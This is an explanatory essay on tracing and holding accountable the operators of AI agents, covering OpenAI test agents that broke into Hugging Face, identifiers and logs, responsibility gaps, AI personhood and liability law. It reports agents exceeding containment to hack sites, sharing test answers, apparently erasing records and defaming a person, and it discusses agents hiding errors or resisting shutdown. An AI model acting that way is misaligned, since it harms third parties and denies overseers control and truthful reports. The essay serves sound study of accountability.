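According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's staff found Hugging Face login credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, which meant the two incidents might be connected. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Three matching details from records that the two companies had collected separately are much stronger evidence than a similar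 writing style.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the model behind the breach was unknown until OpenAI (2026) identified it as its own in a statement on 21 July. Because the test was internal, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so once it recognised its agents, nobody had to search for a customer behind them.

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, says OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Those four days run from the public disclosure, and about a week had passed since the intrusion ended. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but it needed to know that to learn why the intrusion had happened and to be sure that the source had been dealt with.

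Hugging Face learned who was behind the intrusion because OpenAI investigated its own systems and admitted what it had found. If OpenAI had kept its findings to itself, Hugging Face would have had a detailed record of the intrusion and the name of a server, but no explanation. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Outside experts also depended on OpenAI. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, using transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI provided a more complete set in mid-August after the investigators pointed out gaps.

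Victims should also expect trouble using commercial AI models to investigate. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its intrusion with them, their safeguards blocked the records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Shambaugh had similar trouble when chatbots stopped partway through researching his case.

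### Identifying agents from outside

Researchers without access to any company's private records have also linked agents to OpenAI. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller found further sites within hours. He gave the published data to his own agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to an online group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Searching for names and phrases is a quick way to find candidates, but both are easy to copy once they are public.

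Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used more kinds of evidence. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses. They found that agents tried to hack three public data providers in May and June. They linked two of the attempts, against Data USA and an Australian government health institute, to the agents on the wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They did not make the same direct link for the third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library.

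OpenAI later confirmed all three, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. The researchers had been too cautious about New Mexico and right about the other two. That is encouraging, though three cases are a small test. Matching targets and timing can show that two sets of traces probably come from the same agents, but the researchers could name the company only because OpenAI had already acknowledged the agents on the wiki.

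A week later the same team found a tag that seemed to identify the company directly. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined more than 200,000 requests that agents had made to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, recorded by a Portuguese web archive. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of the tagged requests were for data needed to answer one question from a public test of AI search, a comparison of school counsellors and race-related harassment in four states. The match with the question is strong evidence of what the agents were doing, but the tag is weaker evidence of who ran them, because anyone could have added it and the test is open to everyone.

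The team also found 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives that used similar tactics in the same period, but it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* later labelled two cases from October "Model and operator unknown". Another entry names models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families, but this does not identify the operator, because many people can run the same model.

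Outside researchers can study only the traces that survive in public. The *urlquery* records, for example, leave out private scans. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security traced OpenAI agents to 55 sites and found signs that the software had tried to erase records. The only party that knows who is behind an agent may also be slow to tell victims. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took three months to alert his government.

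### Identifiers, signed delegation and logs

Several proposals would make agents easier to trace from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. People who deal with the agent could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. Public lists of AI products do not identify individual instances. The AI Agent Index's entry for *ChatGPT Agent* names OpenAI, L.L.C. as the developer, but a victim could not use it to find out which customer was using the product on a particular night.

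An identifier is most useful for accountability when it is linked to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) calls this identity binding. Signed delegation is one way to do it, and the earlier payroll consultant example shows how it could work.

The consultant first proves who he is to an identity provider, a company that vouches for people when they log in to other services. The provider then issues a short digital document stating that this agent acts for him and may update files on the client's drive until Friday. It signs the document with a secret key. Any website can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the document. When the upload fails and the agent tries the public code-sharing site instead, the site checks the document and finds that it does not cover publishing there. The site can refuse the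 file, or accept it and record who authorised the agent.

Much of the technology for identifying who is behind an agent exists. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes work by South and colleagues that adds credentials for agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons. The paper also identifies a gap, because a site needs to know whose signature counts for a given action as well as whether the signature is genuine. A signed statement from the consultant that he may publish the client's personnel file should not be enough if only the client can give that permission.

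An identifier might have given Shambaugh the operator's name, but to learn whether anyone ordered the attack, he would have needed an activity log of the operator's messages and the changes to the instruction file. Joshi and colleagues report that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, want a durable record of what each agent did and under whose authority.

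Their prototype shows what such a record might contain. A separate program checks each action before the agent takes it, then records which rule it applied, who issued the agent's credentials and which version of the rules was in force. Because the model doesn't write the record, it cannot leave steps out. The prototype is still incomplete because it only simulates credential checks and its log would not reveal later tampering.

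| Record | Who would hold it | What a victim could see | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The model provider or a registry | A number and perhaps a contact address | Nobody checked the name behind the number |
| Signed delegation | The identity provider holds the name; the website keeps the signed document | That an account holder authorised the agent, and for what | Someone stole the account or used a front |
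| Activity log | The operator, with fragments at the model provider and platform | Nothing, until a holder discloses it | Someone deleted or altered entries |

Joshi and colleagues note that the US standards institute, NIST, has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but common standards are still being written. Until they exist, a website may be unable to read an identifier that another company has issued.

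### Anonymity, privacy and operators who do not comply

An agent can be traceable without its operator's name being public. Its identifier could work like a car's number plate, with the public seeing a number while the issuer keeps the name and releases it only under a court order. This would protect an employee who uses an agent to publish criticism of a company from that company's own searches, but not a dissident whose government can order the issuer to disclose the name. Anonymity can also help an investigation. Shambaugh told Rathbun's operator that they could contact him anonymously, and he received the instruction file and an account of how the agent worked. The drawback was that the operator faced no personal consequences.

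The records also create a privacy risk. A company that knows who is behind each agent and which websites the agent visits holds a detailed history of that person's interests and work. Using separate identifiers for different websites, or keeping names and activity logs at different companies, would make that history harder to assemble. But Rathbun's operator divided the agent's work among several providers, which similarly kept any single company from seeing all of it. A system designed to protect privacy would therefore need a lawful way to combine the separated records, with a court or another independent body deciding when to use it.

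Even a valid credential can point to the wrong person. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts, so an investigator who followed the account names would have reached some of the victims first. Delegations that expire quickly would reduce this danger if account holders could also cancel them. The warning about fronts from He and colleagues also applies here, because an operator can pay someone else to register an agent.

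Operators who refuse to take part are a harder problem, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the identifier. Chan and colleagues propose giving operators reasons to adopt identifiers, and they see the strongest case where an agent makes payments or contacts people. A bank or an email service, for example, could turn away agents without identifiers. That works when the operator needs the service and the service can recognise an agent. If the agent logs in as an ordinary person, the service would have to check the identity of its human users too, and everyone would lose some anonymity so that the service could catch a few agents.

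Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. Rathbun would have been easy to check because it described itself as an OpenClaw agent, so GitHub could have asked for its identifier. Another operator could avoid the check by leaving out that description. Such rules would probably work best against careless operators, who have little reason to hide until something goes wrong.

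Identifiers might not have helped Hugging Face either, although OpenAI was willing to identify itself. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to stay off the public internet, so it had little reason to give them credentials to use there. Requiring AI companies to search their records when a victim circulates traces of an attack would work better in such cases, and it would not require a register of every operator. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its own data. If Hugging Face had been able to send OpenAI the server name that day, OpenAI might have recognised its machine before the alert on 19 July.

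## Whether the AI itself can be held accountable

When Scott Shambaugh looked for somebody to answer for the article attacking him, at first he found only the agent that had posted it. Holding such an agent accountable would be convenient, especially if nobody ever finds its operator. People can identify and question today's agents, so agents meet part of the definition of accountability, but a penalty doesn't matter to an agent the way a fine or a dismissal matters to a person. Some philosophers conclude that nobody will be to blame for certain harms. Some researchers want the law to give certain agents legal status and money of their own, so that victims have something to claim against.

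### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, summarise Matthias's view as follows: predicting what a learning machine will do is impossible in principle, so there are situations in which no human can be held responsible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

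1. A person is fairly to blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the machine itself.
4. Therefore, when such an act causes harm, there may be nobody whom anyone can fairly blame.

Sparrow considered the programmers of an autonomous weapon, the officer who sent it into battle and the weapon itself, and found that none of them could fairly be held responsible. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be accountable for deaths in war. A responsibility gap can therefore be a reason not to deploy a machine, although companies may be tempted to use it as an excuse after deploying one.

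In the payroll example, the consultant did not choose the public website, and the model's developer had never heard of his client. If the argument is sound, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the leak. That conclusion would not affect the consultant's duty to explain the leak or his liability for it.

### Replies to the argument

People chose the agent's permissions and decided to deploy it. The consultant gave the agent confidential files and a public account, then left it unsupervised while he slept. He could not have predicted which website it would use, but a careful person could have foreseen that a file might end up in public. Such leaks also become easier to foresee with every published case. After Glow's report on the exposed screenshots, an operator who lets an agent create public pages has less of an excuse than one who did so a year earlier.

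DeBardeleben makes a similar point about the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Nobody directed the agent's individual steps, but OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced hacking techniques, made it less likely to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed. On the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing its assigned task when it broke in. DeBardeleben therefore objects to saying the model "went rogue", because that draws attention away from how a test gained real power over other people's systems.

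This reply does not cover an operator who took every reasonable precaution but whose system had a flaw that nobody knew about. Such an operator may deserve no blame, just as a driver deserves none when well-maintained brakes fail. For similar reasons, Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a serious problem, and Tibebu and Shemtaga class him with those who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. His view seems right for the payroll leak, which resembles an ordinary accident, but it is less satisfying for the attack on Shambaugh, because an article accusing a man of prejudice seems deliberate. John Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people want to punish a wrongdoer but cannot find a suitable one.

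Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci reply that there are four different gaps. In the payroll case, there is a gap in culpability if nobody deserves blame, and a gap in moral accountability if nobody can explain to the 140 employees why their data leaked. If the client were a government department whose officials could not explain the leak to citizens, there would be a gap in public accountability. Finally, there is a gap in active responsibility if the people involved never saw preventing a leak as their job.

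Separating the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. Good logs help people explain what happened, but they don't make anyone culpable. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to fix in advance, and it probably accounts for many leaks. For example, the software vendor whose agents saved the screenshot method as a skill could have made one person responsible for reviewing new skills.

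Some philosophers would close the gap by having people take responsibility beforehand. Daniel Tigard favours a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be so closely tied to a system that they should take vicarious responsibility for it, as a parent apologises and pays for a window their child has broken. Before its agents start work, a company could name someone to answer for whatever they publish.

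An advance commitment secures an explanation and perhaps compensation, but it cannot make the named person deserve blame. It can also produce a scapegoat, because, as Tibebu and Shemtaga show, a company can always complete the paperwork by assigning responsibility to an overseer who had no influence on the outcome. The named person therefore needs the power to change the agent's permissions and switch it off. If an operator dies or disappears without having made a commitment, nobody can make one afterwards on their behalf.

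### Identifying and questioning an agent

An account name or a signed credential can identify an agent, but it is less clear what the name refers to than it would be for a person. MJ Rathbun was an instruction file, a set of accounts and a virtual machine, and its words came from models that its operator switched between. DeBardeleben points out that a language model often keeps nothing from one request to the next unless developers add a memory, so an agent's continuity usually comes from the software around the model. If Rathbun's operator had copied the instruction file to a new machine with new accounts, people could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was the same agent. An investigator should therefore record the whole set-up as it was when the agent acted, including the model version, instructions and permissions.

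An agent can also explain its actions and answer as many questions as people ask, but its answers can be incomplete or wrong, like Rathbun's contradictory comment about who had given it guidance. A model questioned afterward may have no more evidence about why it acted than an outsider reading the same log, yet it can still write a convincing reason. By then, the operator may have edited the instructions or the provider may have replaced the model, in which case the answers come from a different system than the one that acted.

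Investigators can learn more by running the agent again, as Glow did when it reproduced the screenshot leak in its laboratory. They need a saved copy of the original set-up so that they can change one thing at a time, for example by deleting the phrase "take initiative" from the instructions, and see over many runs whether the agent still publishes. They can thus test the agent's explanation without relying on it.

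Even an accurate explanation from an agent is not an account in the full sense, because the agent does not risk prosecution for lying. A human witness who lies to a court knows they run that risk, which gives the court some reason to take their evidence seriously. An agent's answers are closer to data from a flight recorder, although an agent, unlike a flight recorder, can make up a plausible explanation.

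### Whether retraining or deletion is a sanction

After an agent leaks a file, its developer may retrain the model and its operator may delete the agent. DeBardeleben regards such measures as repairs. Retraining only changes a product after the event, whereas a sanction on a human changes the future of the person who acted. People know this in advance, so the prospect of a sanction can influence them before they act. For example, a scientist tempted to hide a failed check knows that a colleague may find out.

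One objection is that models can predict consequences, including their own deletion. DeBardeleben answers with the example of an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent may correctly predict that loosening a numerical tolerance will conceal an error, and loosen it anyway because its instructions reward finishing the run. Better prediction can even help it find a neater shortcut. The agent has no future of its own to protect from the harm it predicts.

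Whether this matters depends on what sanctions are for. If the aim is to prevent the next leak, retraining may work better than punishment, since it changes every copy of the model directly and doesn't rely on fear. But sanctions also deter people from a first offence and show victims that somebody has taken the wrong seriously. Retraining after a leak does nothing to deter the first one, and the employees in the payroll case would probably find it a poor substitute for an apology or a payment.

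| Measure | What it changes | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | How later copies behave | The developer |
| Deleting the agent's instructions and memory | That agent stops in its present form, though the operator can build another | The operator |
| Withdrawing the model | Nobody can use it through that provider | The provider and all its customers |
| Seizing money the agent controls | Victims may receive something, and the agent may be unable to pay for its computers | Whoever owns the money |

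In every row the cost falls on people or companies, with the possible exception of money that has no human owner.

Future systems might have lasting preferences about their own survival, and DeBardeleben accepts that penalties could then work on them somewhat as they do on people. But he warns against deliberately giving systems such preferences, because an agent with a strong interest in surviving might resist being switched off or hide its faults to keep its authority. Hannah Fry's experiment with the agent Cass is a small reason to take the warning seriously. It is unclear why Cass gave away its passwords, but the threats to its memory did not make it more careful with other people's information.

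DeBardeleben would instead put the pressure outside the model. The process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves it or audits it later. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype along these lines, in which a separate program checks and records actions.

### The impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga go beyond the philosophical argument and offer a mathematical proof that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided up. They describe a group of people and AI agents whose actions influence one another, and they set four conditions for an acceptable division of responsibility:

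- Members bear responsibility only if their actions changed the probability of the outcome.
- A member's share cannot be larger than the probability with which that member could have predicted the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- At least one member has a share above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a loop, in which a person influences an agent and the agent influences the person before the outcome occurs. It also assumes that an agent's behaviour mixes following human wishes with acting on private information, that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, and that members can foresee an outcome, at least partly, if and only if they have some influence on it.

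The result depends on a number between 0 and 1 called compound autonomy, or *a*. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate it by multiplying the probability that the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If a loop has several agents, they use the lowest figure. They prove that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*, so nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than that. In a loop with *n* members, the shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the total is below 1, and some responsibility belongs to nobody.

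With one agent and one operator, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the agent acts outside its operator's approval 80% of the time and its beliefs are 75% independent of the operator's. Its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Each of the two can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, which leaves at least 0.2 unassigned. A loop of ten has a threshold of 0.9, so a pair reaches the impossible region at a lower compound autonomy than a large team does. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the formula is clear.

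However, many pairs do not form a loop. The payroll consultant gave his instructions, slept, and learned about the posting afterwards, so the theorem does not apply to him. Rathbun's operator is a harder case, because the agent reported comments on its code and the operator replied. Whether they formed a loop depends on whether those exchanges helped produce the attack on Shambaugh or the agent wrote it between messages. The theorem may therefore cover an operator who kept in touch, but it leaves out one who paid no attention, so it is a poor guide to where accountability breaks down in practice.

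The second condition is also much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose a group consists of one driver, who speeds round a bend with a one in a hundred chance of demolishing a garden wall, and demolishes it. The second condition limits the driver's share of responsibility to at most 0.01, while the fourth requires it to be 1, so the conditions conflict even without an AI or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that an acceptable division exists below the threshold avoids this problem only by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. Many accidents are unlikely, yet people still hold careless drivers fully responsible for them. The sensible response to the theorem is therefore to drop the second condition, because a person can be wholly responsible for an unlikely result of a risk they should not have taken.

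The model also allows an AI to bear some of the responsibility. If an agent in a two-member loop has a compound autonomy of 0.3, its operator can bear at most 0.7, and the agent must bear the rest for the shares to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga count that as an acceptable division. But if DeBardeleben is right that an agent cannot bear consequences, then in practice no one bears the agent's 0.3, even though its autonomy is well below the supposed threshold.

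Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself. In their worked examples, which use assumed figures, a group of doctors and medical agents scores 0.175 against a threshold of 0.667, and a group of traders and trading agents scores 0.621, just below the same threshold. Nobody has yet measured compound autonomy in a working system to see whether it falls above or below the threshold.

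They do make the useful practical point that showing operators what an agent is about to do can make its action more foreseeable at the time, whereas an audit after the event cannot. They also mention joint and several liability, which avoids dividing responsibility by letting a court hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. This matters for the people and companies a victim can sue.

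### Legal personhood for agents with no owner

These replies rely on finding a responsible person, and sometimes there may be none. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the system runs on for years, and then it harms someone. A court would find no responsible person. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that the law could treat the agent itself as a person for limited purposes.

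Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. Companies have it, so they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although they cannot vote. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems. On this view, lawmakers could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it political rights, and let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

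Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on maritime law. A ship can do great damage in a port while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a claimant bring a case against the ship itself. Officials seize the ship, and if no owner comes to defend it and pay the claim, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claimant. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software. The agent would need a stable legal address, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identity that it uses to sign its actions.

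The comparison with ships works better for an agent's money than for its software. Seizing a ship takes a single valuable object out of use and gives even an absent owner a reason to pay for its release. If a court seizes one copy of an agent, other copies can keep running, and the seized copy may be worth nothing to a buyer. An ownerless agent also has nobody to pay for its release, so the victim's compensation has to come from whatever assets the agent holds.

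An AI agent may be able to pay very little in damages. If it earns $100 a month more than it spends on servers, and the 140 employees in the payroll case win a total of $50,000, it would need more than 40 years to pay them. The court might also be unable to reach the agent's funds if they were in a cryptocurrency wallet and only the agent had the key.

Someone who wins a judgment against an agent could collect only if money had been set aside before the agent caused harm. A registry could require a deposit or an insurance policy, and base the amount on what the agent can access. An agent that can read personnel files and publish on the web would need much more cover than one that posts weather reports. A bank or insurer that obeys court orders would have to hold the money, and the agent should not be able to withdraw it. Banks and hosting companies could refuse to serve agents whose registration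 had lapsed, which would give the people who set agents up a reason to keep paying.

Such a scheme would suit an agent that somebody deliberately built to outlast them. It would help less with an agent whose operator forgot it, and least with one whose operator is hiding. Leibo and colleagues say personhood might also help with agents whose owners cannot be identified, but Rathbun's operator took so much trouble to make the agent hard to trace that they would hardly have registered it and paid a deposit.

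In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue more broadly that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, so that they have something to lose from conflict with people and something to gain from cooperation. This would give the systems the stake that DeBardeleben says they lack, but it would also create the danger he sees in giving them one. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post about proposed American laws, takes no side on personhood but notes another danger, that AI systems able to own property could legally accumulate resources and power. For a leak of personnel files, a deposit would achieve the useful part of Salib and Goldstein's proposal without requiring the agent to care about money.

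### Personhood as a shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in 2017. If the law treats a machine as a person, the people behind it can shift the blame to it, and victims may be able to sue only something that cannot pay. In the payroll example, the consultant might register his agent as a legal person with a deposit of $1,000. After the leak, the employees would sue the agent and receive about $7 each, and the consultant would keep his fees.

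Courts already face this problem with companies, and sometimes make the owners pay if they have abused the company's separate legal status. That remedy works only if the company has an owner. Lynn LoPucki examines ownerless companies controlled by software, which he calls "algorithmic entities". He argues that existing company law may already allow people to set them up, that criminals would find them attractive, and that governments have little reason to prevent them because they compete to register companies.

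A lawmaker could answer part of the objection by keeping the operator liable even when the agent has its own legal status. Victims could claim the deposit at once and still pursue the operator if the operator was identified later. Because registering an agent would no longer protect its operator, operators would have less reason to register, and the rule would again depend on banks and hosts turning away unregistered agents.

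Argentina has come closest to testing whether an AI itself can be held accountable. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill that would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run without shareholders. Citing legal analyses of the draft, The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. A leak two years after formation might fall outside that liability, depending on how the final text defines those obligations.

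President Javier Milei argues that a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would deal with a named body instead of hidden software. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing a clearly accountable human creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei is right that it helps victims to have the name and address of whoever harmed them. But Harari's objection still holds for the payment of claims, since a named body with no money can't compensate the people it harms. The bill provides for a human guarantor, which suggests that its drafters saw this problem too. It had not passed by late August 2026, when Beraza (2026) reported in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* that the government was negotiating changes to win votes.

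### Laws that forbid AI personhood

Several American states have banned legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists bans in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The sponsor of a similar Oklahoma bill, which passed the state House 94 to 2, said it would prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

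*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) bars any court, legislature or rule-making body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, bodies of water or the weather. Its definition of personhood includes the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so it appears to rule out the limited, company-like status that Leibo and colleagues have in mind. It probably doesn't stop a court from seizing an agent's software or money as ordinary property, because that wouldn't require treating the agent as a person. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

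*Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* reports that an Ohio bill would go further and deny AI systems legal rights as property owners. Under such a rule, money in an ownerless agent's account would have to belong to someone else or to no one, and a court would need to decide which before using it to pay a victim.

The bans prevent an operator from telling victims to sue the agent, but they don't help anyone find the operator. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that they add little to corporate accountability, because the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. The Regulatory Review mainly objects that none of the laws or pending bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could ban AI personhood for ten years, after which the ban would lapse unless legislators renewed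 it. That would keep operators from shifting liability to their agents for now and let legislators reconsider if ownerless agents became common. In the meantime, a state could require anyone who launches an agent that can run without them to post a deposit or carry insurance, and none of the four bans appears to prevent this.

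## Which people and companies can be made to answer in law

No court can yet collect damages from an AI agent, so a victim has to sue a person or a company. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays for the damage agents cause or how careful a developer has to be. Lawyers therefore predict the outcome from the ordinary law of negligence, defamation and data protection. These laws vary by country, and the table gives only the usual position.

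| Party | What the claimant must usually prove | Best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Careless set-up or supervision that caused a harm the law compensates; for libel, a damaging statement and often some fault | Nobody could have foreseen this publication | The most exposed party, if anyone can find them |
| Operator's employer | An employee was at fault while doing the employer's work | The employee was acting for private ends | Usually liable along with the employee |
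| Developer or model provider | A flaw in the model or its safeguards that caused the harm | The operator chose the task and the permissions | Uncertain, but worse for a company that ran the agent itself |
| Platform | In the US, that it helped create the material; in the EU, usually that it knew of the material and did nothing | Someone else supplied the material | Rarely liable before it receives a complaint |

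### Why fault is hard to prove

Negligence is the usual claim for careless harm. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable harm. The payroll consultant was asleep when his agent published the personnel file, and nobody decided to publish it or read it first. Most of the claim would be easy to show if he had posted the file himself, because he would have chosen a public website and could have seen what was in the file. Instead, the employees have to find fault in an earlier decision, such as giving the agent a public account, which may have looked harmless when he made it, and most of the evidence is in his own logs.

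Claims that depend on knowledge or intent are even harder to prove. An operator who never read a post can truthfully say they had no view on its accuracy. A claimant can't rely on the agent's intent instead, because the law does not recognise an AI as having a state of mind, as TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* points out.

Some evidence helps claimants. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an adviser at the security company KnowBe4, argues that "misconfiguration" may be a damaging word for a company to use about an incident. Using it can amount to admitting that the agent had more access than its task required, even though the word sounds like bad luck. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That reasoning is unfair to an operator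 who took every sensible precaution, so operators should record their precautions before anything goes wrong.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316). Defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

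In practice the section may be narrower than it sounds, because a defendant can recast much of the argument about autonomy as one about foreseeability. The consultant could not argue in a Californian court that he is not liable because the agent chose the website by itself, but he could argue that no careful person would have expected an agent to choose a public website. The section also creates no new right to sue, so the employees would still have to prove negligence or some other claim.

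### The operator

The operator, who set the agent up, is the natural first defendant. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them are likely to accept the airline's argument.

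A court would probably find the payroll consultant careless, since he gave an unattended agent both confidential files and a public account. He would have a stronger defense on harm, because an employee whose salary has become public may have suffered only distress or financial loss. Courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes no injury or damage to property.

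The client has an easier claim, because the consultant presumably promised to keep its files confidential. If the file also revealed the client's commission formula, the client could sue over that too. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, it would have to prove that the formula was a trade secret and that the consultant breached a duty by disclosing it. To get damages, it would also have to prove that he knew or ought to have known that the disclosure was unlawful. He plainly did not know, so the argument would be about what he should have known. His best defence is the client's own conduct. If the client gave his agent access to its files without asking how the agent worked, it may not have taken reasonable steps to keep the formula secret, and the formula would then not qualify as a trade secret.

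Countries differ on whether someone suing for defamation, which covers false and damaging statements about a person, has to prove that the publisher was at fault. Under English law, the claimant generally doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless about the truth, and the publisher has to prove that the statement was true. In the United States, a private individual has to prove at least carelessness. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

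MJ Rathbun's operator denies having read the article about Scott Shambaugh before it appeared. If a court considered Shambaugh a public figure, that denial could defeat his defamation claim, although he could reply that letting an agent publish criticism of named people without reading it first is reckless. He would also have to show that the accusation of prejudice is a statement of fact, because American courts generally do not treat opinion as defamatory. Not having read the article beforehand is a much weaker excuse for leaving it online for days after learning of it.

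### Duties over personal data

European data protection law is more useful to the 140 employees than negligence law, because it puts more of the burden of proof on the organisations involved. The main duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. In the payroll case, the client is the controller and the consultant is a processor, who handles the data on the client's behalf. If the consultant had used the data for his own purposes, he would count as a controller too.

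Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. If the consultant reads his log on Monday and tells the client at 9 a.m., the client has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, and it can send an incomplete notice and add details later. Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, which it probably is when sick notes and an accusation of theft are online. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, so anyone responding to a leak should check which version applies.

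The deadline does not depend on who caused the breach. A company that spends three days working out whether its agent acted alone may miss the deadline, even if it did nothing else wrong.

Article 82 entitles victims to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice requires them to prove an infringement, actual damage and a link between the two, but a controller must prove that it was not at fault to escape liability. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court ruled that the agency had to prove its security was adequate. It also ruled that fear of misuse can count as damage if it is well founded. The client and the consultant can each be liable to the employees for the full amount, and can then dispute how to divide it between them.

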